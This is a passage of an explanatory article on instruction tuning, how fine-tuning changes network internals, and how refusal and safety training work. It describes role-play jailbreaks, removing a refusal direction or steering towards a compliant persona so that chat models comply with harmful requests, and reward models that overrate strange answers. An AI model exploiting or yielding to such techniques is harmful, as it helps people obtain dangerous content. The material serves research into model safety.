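| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Answers only | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on poems wrote an ordinary explanation rather than a poem. Training on the other tasks left small traces in the answers. The maths model, for example, often ended answers about other subjects with four hash signs and a number, as the answers in its training data do. It wrote fully in the style of that data only when the request resembled a maths problem.

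The chess-trained models were the exception. They answered nearly every request with a list of moves, so not just any fine-tuning makes a model follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that these models failed partly because chess games begin in so few ways, which makes the first tokens extremely predictable.

The team even got a base model to follow instructions without training it at all. They multiplied its probability for each next token by a factor from a small set of handwritten rules:

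p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where w is the token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. There were only three rules. One steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer, another penalises tokens that have already appeared, and the last changes the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. (These include "I" and "should", with which the base model tended to begin needless refusals.) Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of comparisons with these rules, about as many as after training on maths problems. Without the rule about ending the answer, it won 10.4%.

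None of the rules refers to what the user asked for, so the base model must supply the ability to respond to the specific request. But a win rate of 24% is far below 50%, and the researchers chose the rules and their strengths by trying them on sample requests. The experiment shows that a few rules are enough to produce a rough form of instruction following, but not that they can replace instruction tuning. It also does not show that actual fine-tuning makes a simple change inside the network, even if the change in the output is simple. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the last layers change much more than the middle ones.

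### The case that fine-tuning adds more

All these experiments judged answers mainly by how good they seemed to a person or a language model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that this is the wrong test for tasks with a correct answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 demonstrations of mathematics, coding, instruction following, or questions that take two steps to answer, and measured the results with standard tests.

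Scores kept rising with more data. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted them with a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D is the number of demonstrations and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the data would multiply the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, taking a model from 40% to 46%. (Such a law can only hold over a limited range, since no score can exceed 100%.) The curves were more regular for mathematics, coding and two-step questions than for instruction following, which is the ability most of the earlier experiments were about. Models that started out better also stayed ahead at every amount of data, so pretraining still mattered a great deal.

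To separate style from reasoning, the team had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 demonstrations and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

Their most telling comparison used two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and the other on 1,000 solved maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging their answers to the same problems, picked the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24%. On two-step questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model. The maths result is still a serious problem for the earlier evidence, because it shows that a judge can overwhelmingly favour the model that is more often wrong.

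The maths demonstrations may have taught the model to write out the steps of a solution, which it could already do but usually didn't, rather than how to reason. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". An and colleagues' results provide some evidence for that explanation. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B base model scored 55.7% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. The models and test conditions differ too much for a precise comparison, but a score of this size doesn't require 1,000 demonstrations. In An and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning on the Alpaca data lowered the score to 51.0%.

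Raghavendra and colleagues also challenged the claim that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, then fine-tuned the model on descriptions of the events. It answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of those that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the singer with the year's most streamed song. A version first trained on older two-step questions answered 81% and 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, and earlier practice can help the model use them. But the claim allows for some knowledge from fine-tuning, and a hundred news events are very little compared with what a model learns from trillions of tokens.

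### Measuring the addition in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "capabilities" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model to get a given result. For a task T, such as solving grade-school maths problems, and a target score δ, such as 70%, they define the task complexity as

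C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Here θ is a model's weights, P is a program that can use them, and len(P) is the program's length in bits. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the model's help. This length excludes the weights but includes everything else someone adds, such as instructions, examples, training data or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

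This puts the different kinds of evidence on one scale. A program can contain a prompt, as with URIAL; a few demonstrations and code to fine-tune the model on them, as with LIMA; or a trained LoRA addition. The team compressed the text in these programs using the model's own predictions, so a text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. Text to which the model assigns a high probability therefore adds little to the program's length. The answer "Canberra" in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.5%, would take 7.6 bits.

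Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many such programs on three open base models. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of that program may not be information about mathematics, since the Python script alone took up about 3,700 bits in the programs that used prompts. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

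The team measured instruction following with IFEval, a test whose requests include rules that software can check, such as "use only lowercase". The base models reached their best scores only with programs of more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). That is thousands of times longer than the program for maths, though still tiny next to the terabytes of text used in pretraining. This result fits An and colleagues' finding that the requests in the training data matter most for detailed requirements.

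The definition includes a target score, which is the basis of the reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program may be enough for a good result even if the best possible result takes far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program the size of a single image file, and much longer programs could not improve on this substantially. On this view, rising scores are compatible with the hypothesis and show that the last few points take more information than the first. The reply is convincing, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program must be, or how high it must score, to count as superficial.

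They also compared base models with finished ones that had gone through SFT and further training. With the base version of Olmo3-7B, reaching the best score took a program of about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval. With the finished version, programs larger than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3, a smaller model, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. So the training after pretraining made existing performance much easier to get and also raised the highest score the team could reach.

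Part of this effect may come from training for the tests. The finished models' training data included the GSM8K training problems and examples built on IFEval's rules, so the results probably overstate how much the same training would help with an unrelated task.

The lengths are only upper bounds. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so a shorter one than the team found may exist. The lengths also don't measure the work of finding the program, which may require trying many prompts or training on a large dataset to produce a few kilobytes that work well. And a short program can change behaviour a lot, since changing an instruction from "answer" to "refuse" takes very few bits.

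IFEval is also a narrow measure of instruction following. It checks formal constraints, such as whether an answer avoids commas, and not whether the answer is true, useful or sensible, so a model could get full marks while giving terrible advice or helping with a scam. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got a score of 26.6% even when they started from an Olmo3-7B network with random weights instead of pretrained ones, presumably because some of the rules are easy to satisfy with nonsense.

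## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Most of the evidence on instruction tuning comes from models' answers, but researchers can also look inside the network. They can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version to find internal differences that accompany the new behaviour. To show that one of these differences helps cause the behaviour, they have to alter that part of the network while it runs and check whether the answers change.

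### Activations and how to compare them

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, using several attention heads that each respond to different relations between words. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector. Researchers call the vector's numbers at a given layer "activations".

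SFT changes the weights, and so the same text produces different activations. A common measure of the difference is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

where a and b are the two models' activations at the same layer and position. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### Attention to the instruction

An early account came from Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, who compared LLaMA 7B with Vicuna, a chat model made by fine-tuning it on conversations that users had shared. They wanted to know which words of a prompt influence the answer. They defined the importance of a prompt token x for an answer token y as the drop in y's probability when x is missing:

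I(x, y) = p(y | context) − p(y | context without x).

They estimated this from gradients to save computation. They then rescaled the scores so that the most important prompt token for each answer token got 10, and ignored scores of 7 or less. Finally, they computed a density for each prompt token, which is higher when the token matters to many answer tokens. A prompt token that scores 10 for one answer token has a density of 1, and one that scores 10 for four has a density of 2.8.

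Instruction words had a higher density in Vicuna's answers than in LLaMA's on all three sets of prompts. On LIMA's test prompts, the average was 1.56 for Vicuna and 1.27 for LLaMA. Among Vicuna's own answers, the average was 1.62 when it did what the prompt asked and 1.28 when it did not. In one example, where the prompt asked for an analysis of an email's tone, both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to analyse it.

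These results are correlations and fairly weak evidence about the mechanism. An answer that follows an instruction will depend on the instruction's words, so the density may only reflect that Vicuna follows instructions more often.

Wu and colleagues also examined the weights. For each attention head, they listed pairs of related words that activate it, then counted the pairs containing instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify". In the first eight layers, 66% of the heads whose count for an instruction verb had changed had gained pairs. For common verbs the figure was 50%, the level expected by chance. Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version differed similarly in those layers (69% against 53%), but the difference was not significant in the last eight layers of either family. The feed-forward layers changed less. The share of their main directions that ChatGPT judged useful for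 writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, while the share useful for translation fell by one percentage point.

The base model was already sensitive to instructions. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) measured how much attention patterns changed when instructions were added to sentences. In LLaMA, they changed clearly in the early layers, but the effect faded in deeper ones. In Alpaca and Vicuna, which are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, the effect grew stronger in the deeper layers. This is again only a comparison, but it fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that base models can already match answers to requests.

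Language models seem to use partly different attention heads to follow instructions and few-shot prompts. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) uses an intervention to rank attention heads by how much they contribute to the correct next token, once when the prompt gives the task as an instruction and once when it gives examples. Only 7 of the top 20 heads appeared in both lists for Llama 3.2 3B, and only 4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The overlap was no larger in the versions with post-training, meaning all the training after pretraining. Good performance with examples therefore doesn't show that a model would handle a plain instruction in the same way.

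### Which layers change, and which matter

Zhao and colleagues found that SFT changes the last layers most. They compared base models with versions that had gone through SFT but no preference training, using OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. One measure they used, centred kernel alignment, shows how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in the other. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it stayed above 0.98 (out of 1) for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer.

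One possible reason is that the network forms its output in the last layers, so a change in the style of answers should show up there even if little else has changed. When the team tried to predict the next token from the activations at each layer of that model, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose as high as 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

A large change may not be important, so Zhao and colleagues tried two interventions. In the first, they replaced blocks of layers in base models with the same blocks from the SFT versions. In the 13B model, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001 or 0.002 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These effects are too small to support much of a conclusion, and MMLU mainly tests knowledge, which SFT is not expected to improve.

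The other intervention had larger effects. The team trained LoRA additions in only some of the layers and tested the models on the GSM8K maths problems. Training only the second fifth of the layers gave OLMo 2 7B a score of 37.5%, compared with 28% for training all of them. Training only the last fifth, where the layers normally change most, gave the 1B model 13.5%, compared with 19% for training all of them.

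The exact figures are less reliable than that general pattern. The best choice was the second fifth of the layers for the 7B model, the middle three fifths for the 13B model, and the second and third fifths for the 32B model. Choosing the best of several options after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate the gain, which was only about 3 points for the two larger models. The experiment was also about training for mathematics, and instruction following may depend on different layers.

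### Facts, truth and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether post-training moves a model's factual knowledge. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its activations. Then they gave it a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at a single layer and position with the corresponding one from the true statement. If this made the model more likely to judge the false statement true, the replacement activation carried relevant information. Repeating the test across layers and positions showed where the information was.

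The maps for Llama 3.1 8B and a version with only SFT were almost identical, with correlations between 0.979 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. Du and colleagues also moved activations from one model to the other. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but transfers in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts usable while adding some new ones.

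They also looked for directions in the activations. To find one, researchers average the activations for two groups of inputs, such as true and false statements, and subtract one average from the other. They can then add this direction to the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, or remove it:

steering: h ← h + αv

removal: h ← h − (h·v)v

Here h is the activation vector, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), and α sets the strength. Du and colleagues found that the direction for truth was very similar before and after post-training, and each model's direction worked in the other. Post-training clearly changed the direction for refusal. The post-trained model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's did not work in the post-trained model.

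### Splitting activations into features

Individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret, because the same number may respond to legal terms, French words and computer code. One explanation is that the network represents more concepts than the vector has numbers, so their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network, trained on another model's activations, that rewrites each vector x as a much longer list of features c and then reconstructs x from it:

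c = ReLU(Mx + b),  x̂ = Mᵀc.

M and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + α Σ|cᵢ|,

so the reconstruction x̂ has to be accurate, but every active feature adds to the cost. Most features are therefore zero for any given token, and many of the others have a recognisable meaning, such as a type of list or a phrase used in apologies.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used ready-made sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model with 26 layers. The largest autoencoder splits vectors of 1,152 numbers into 262,144 features. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of the model on four tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference), solving maths problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The table gives the cosine similarity between each fine-tuned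 copy and the original.

| Training | Examples | Raw activations, layer 7 | Raw activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Maths | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that meaning changes a lot even though the raw activations stay stable. That may be right, but the contrast comes partly from how the two are measured. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.96, two vectors of equal length are 16 degrees apart and differ by 28% of their length. These autoencoders also set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so a small shift can switch it on or off. Chopra doesn't report a comparison with random changes of the same size, which would show how much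 of the drop this explains.

Chopra calls the starting model the base model, but the "IT" in its name stands for instruction-tuned. The results therefore show what further SFT does to a model that already follows instructions, not how instruction following first arises.

Chopra also reports, from a different test, that refusal training alters early layers more than the other tasks do. For each copy, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, shifted the original activations along each one, and looked at which features switched on or off. Refusal training affected 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. At the same layers, the numbers were 10 and 20 for maths, 10 and 10 for inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calling.

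However, Chopra counted only the ten most affected features for each unusually disruptive direction, so the 30 and 10 mean only that refusal training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by the similarities in the table, refusal training changed layer 7 slightly less than inference or maths training did. When a language model sorted the affected features by topic, it put only 2 of the 30 at layer 7, and none of the 10 at layer 22, in the safety category. The evidence that safety training works unusually early in the network is therefore weak. Chopra changed activations to see which features responded but did not test the effect on the model's answers, so the study does not link the features to behaviour.

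### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the activations of chat models, including Llama 2-Chat, controls much of their refusal of harmful requests. Removing this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. But chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so this difference could represent harmfulness, refusal, or a mixture of the two.

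In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and their colleagues tried to separate how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They studied chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, including cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place.

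The grouping is a correlation, so the researchers also steered the models. Adding either direction to a harmless request could produce a refusal. To tell the directions apart, they added a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

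A reader of the team's online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words typical of refusals more likely. If so, it might make "No" more likely regardless of whether the model judges a request harmful. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects that judgement, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not.

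The harmfulness signal can help identify harmful prompts even when a model fails to refuse them. A detector based on it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model for detecting unsafe text. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the signal. The experiments used only chat models, so they do not show whether the signal came from pretraining or later training.

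More recent work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies different directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Steering along any of them had similar effects on how often models refused, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Removing a direction computed from all eleven kinds suppressed refusals broadly. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing selected sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B reduced one kind of refusal more than others.

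These interventions suggest that the kinds of refusal tested share a large component, with smaller differences between them. Refusal in general may be more complicated. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions together failed to capture refusals outside the safety setting in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

### The assistant as a character

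A base model can continue a text in the voice of almost any character, while a chat model normally answers as one character, the assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

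It was similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' ordinary answers were very close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles.

Steering the model along the axis changed its behaviour. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The team also tried to jailbreak the model by asking it to play a character who would help with a harmful request. This produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of request without a character. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate, often because the model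 answered harmlessly instead of refusing.

Models can also move along the axis without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant's end when helping with code but moved away from it when discussing emotional problems or the model's own nature. In a separate test with different roles, models tended to answer the next question more harmfully when their activations were further from the assistant's end (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered. The model was about equally far from the assistant when playing an angel or a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

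To limit such movement, the researchers set a minimum τ for the component of the activations along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

This raises the component to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves h unchanged. Applying this to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to the role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

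A model's character can affect refusal even when the character and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards a compliant character. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the outputs were incoherent.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the assistant axis comes from post-training. They took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, and had those models continue phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more descriptions of supportive jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer of religious or spiritual callings. Because the base models had never learned to be an assistant, this is fairly strong evidence that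 the axis builds on helpful human characters from the pretraining text. Lu and colleagues think post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. The post-trained models had gone through more than SFT, so the experiment can't show which stage added these associations.

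## Why safety training starts from a model that follows instructions

Developers normally teach a model to follow instructions before they teach it to refuse harmful requests, and people often describe instruction following as a precondition for safety tuning. If a base model already contains much of the assistant's character, a developer could in principle teach it to refuse straight away.

That description combines four claims. A model can only refuse if it treats a text as a request. Following instructions creates much of the risk that refusals address. Preference training compares answers, so it needs answers worth comparing. A method that relies on a model to criticise its own answers needs the model to do so when told to. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and none of them implies that SFT has to come first.

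### A refusal needs a request

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. As with the story about the frog, GPT-3 treated the prompt as one line in a list and responded with more questions, including how to get out of paying for a car and how to get away with murder. It neither helped with the theft nor refused.

A model that reads text this way has nothing to refuse. If a developer trained it to continue such lines with "I cannot help with that", the training would also teach it that a reply comes next, which is the basic lesson of instruction tuning. So refusal depends to some extent on instruction following, but a developer could teach both in one stage, using a set of demonstrations that contains both helpful answers and refusals.

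Refusing harmful instructions may not require fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the original LLaMA 7B. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

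However, each of these prompts labelled the instruction as a user's turn and ended where the assistant's turn begins, which signals to a base model that an assistant's reply should follow. One reader commented that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

The models may also have learned to refuse from other chatbots. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data could include its refusals. Readers also pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, Qwen 1.5's successor, put instruction data into pretraining, and that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. The original LLaMA is a better test because nearly all its data predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful instructions.

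LLaMA's refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction from the activations almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models but did not work in LLaMA. Kissane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma, and may have changed LLaMA more substantially. LLaMA was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could explain part of the difference.

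A further check in the comments used Pythia 12B, a base model with a publicly documented pretraining corpus. It refused 13% of the harmful instructions with a plain user-and-assistant template. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were only statements that it was unable to help. The refusal rate depends too much on the prompt to be a good estimate of how safe a base model is. But the results show that a prompt can be enough for a base model to treat text as a request and decline it, and fine-tuning makes this behavior much more reliable.

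### Helpfulness creates part of the risk

InstructGPT answered the question about the grocery store with a paragraph of tips, which included disguising the goods and bribing an employee. OpenAI had told the contractors who produced its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of the resulting models is that, in most cases, they follow an instruction even if that could cause harm.

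The team also measured this with an automatic toxicity score from 0 to 1. The models continued passages of text after an instruction to be polite and respectful, an instruction to be biased and offensive, or no instruction. The table gives average scores for the largest models.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
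| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic when told to be offensive. So the training made the model follow both instructions more closely, rather than making it more or less toxic in general. The SFT model fits this pattern less well, because it was less toxic than GPT-3 even when told to be offensive. The large increase appeared only after RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model's continuations were very short or degenerate, which would make its low scores less reassuring.

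In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a helpful-only model by RLHF, using only human judgements of helpfulness. They saved copies of the model during training and scored their answers to 64 prompts chosen to draw out harmful behaviour. The answers became more harmful as training went on. They write that this was probably because the model became more willing to help with dangerous tasks.

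Base models are not safe either. A user who knows how to write a suitable opening can get a base model to continue a harmful document, and instruction tuning removes the need for that skill. This is a good reason to train a model to refuse before releasing it, but only a weak reason to teach it to follow instructions first, because a developer could teach both at the same time.

Some developers also keep the stages separate so that they can test for dangerous abilities, such as those relevant to cyberattacks or biological weapons. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that helpful-only models are important for this testing. A model that has already learned to refuse will often decline to answer the test questions.

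### Preference training needs answers worth comparing

The best-known argument for starting with SFT concerns RLHF, and InstructGPT shows how it works. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This produced the SFT model.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team trained a reward model on these rankings.
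3. The SFT model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to score higher.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the reward model r has the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred and y₂ is the other one. If the reward model scores y₁ one point higher than y₂, it gives the contractor's choice a 73% probability and the loss is 0.31. If it scores y₁ one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

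The last step needs a restraint, because a reward model is only an imperfect guide to what people like. If training pushes a language model far enough towards high scores, the model may find strange answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore added a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the SFT model. The training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_SFT),

or the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the SFT model. For a given prompt, the divergence is

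KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)],

where π is the model in training, π_SFT is a fixed copy of the SFT model, and the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as π makes some answers much likelier than π_SFT did. The number β sets how much this costs. OpenAI used 0.02. Human ratings were best with values around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with either 0 or 2. (The final InstructGPT objective also has a term that rewards predicting pretraining text, which reduced the loss of performance on standard tests.)

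RLHF starts from the SFT model, the KL penalty measures how far the trained model moves from it, and most of the answers the contractors ranked came from it and similar SFT models.

Human comparisons suggest that it was well suited to these jobs. Contractors liked GPT-3's answers least. GPT-3 did better with a prompt containing examples, which two of the researchers had competed to find by each experimenting for an hour. The SFT model did better still, and InstructGPT did best. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time, and to the SFT model's about 73% of the time. (The last figure comes from a separate comparison, so it does not contradict the order.)

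### How often a good answer turns up

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model actually produces. If a safe and useful answer to some prompt has probability p, the chance that k independent samples contain at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a base model gives such an answer with probability 0.001, ten samples will include at least one about 1% of the time. Raising the probability to 0.3 through SFT increases that to about 97%.

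The same problem affects the rankings. OpenAI's contractors saw at most nine answers to a prompt. If each answer had a 0.001 probability of being good, fewer than one prompt in a hundred would have had a good answer among them, and the contractors would have spent most of their time comparing bad answers. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 sampled answers. About 256 of them would have been good at the lower probability, compared with about 77,000 at the higher one.

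The KL penalty causes less trouble than it might seem to. The model that maximises the objective exactly is

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that was impossible before stays impossible, but one that was merely rare can become common. With β = 0.02, an answer rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.3 if its reward is just 0.12 higher than that of all the alternatives. With β = 2 the difference has to be 12, so it makes sense that such a large penalty worked badly. But this formula describes the best possible result. To get there, the training still has to come across the good answer.

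The sampling argument is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because it assumes every answer is either good or worthless, but a reward model gives graded scores. If it scores a clumsy reply higher than a list of unrelated questions, and a clear reply higher than a clumsy one, training can improve the language model in small steps, even if no excellent answers are sampled at the start.

Bai and colleagues provide direct evidence that RLHF can work when it starts directly from a pretrained model. They trained their RLHF models this way, including the helpful-only model and a comparison model trained to be both helpful and harmless. In earlier work, they had first used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. They dropped this step because it helped little compared with reinforcement learning.

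However, the human comparisons for their reward models came from that earlier work, in which people had ranked answers from other models. The new models therefore did not have to supply good answers for ranking. This suggests only that preference training needs a source of reasonable answers, which need not be the model being trained.

OpenAI's experiments don't settle whether SFT was necessary for InstructGPT. The team tried several starting points for reinforcement learning, varying the number of passes over the demonstrations (one or two) and the amount of pretraining text mixed in. The choice made little difference, but every starting point had been trained on the demonstrations. The reward model depended less on SFT. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results whether they started it from GPT-3, the SFT model, or a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets.

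### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harm with judgements by a language model. People still write the principles that guide these judgements, which together form the "constitution". One principle, for example, is to prefer the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Bai and colleagues carried out the method as follows:

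1. They took their helpful-only model and had it answer 182,831 prompts likely to produce harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model generated the rest from examples.
2. They told the model to point out what was harmful in its answer, using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
3. They told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. For each prompt, they collected four such revisions, each with its own critique.
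4. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, together with the helpful-only model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.
5. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to the harmful prompts. Another model judged which answer in each pair was less harmful according to a randomly chosen principle.
6. They trained a reward model on these judgements and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning on the model from step 4.

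In the paper's example, a user asks for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model recommends an app with the made-up name VeryEasyHack. When prompted to criticise this answer, the model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Its revised answer advises against doing it and warns of legal trouble. The training data pairs the original question with the revised answer, leaving out the first answer and the criticism.

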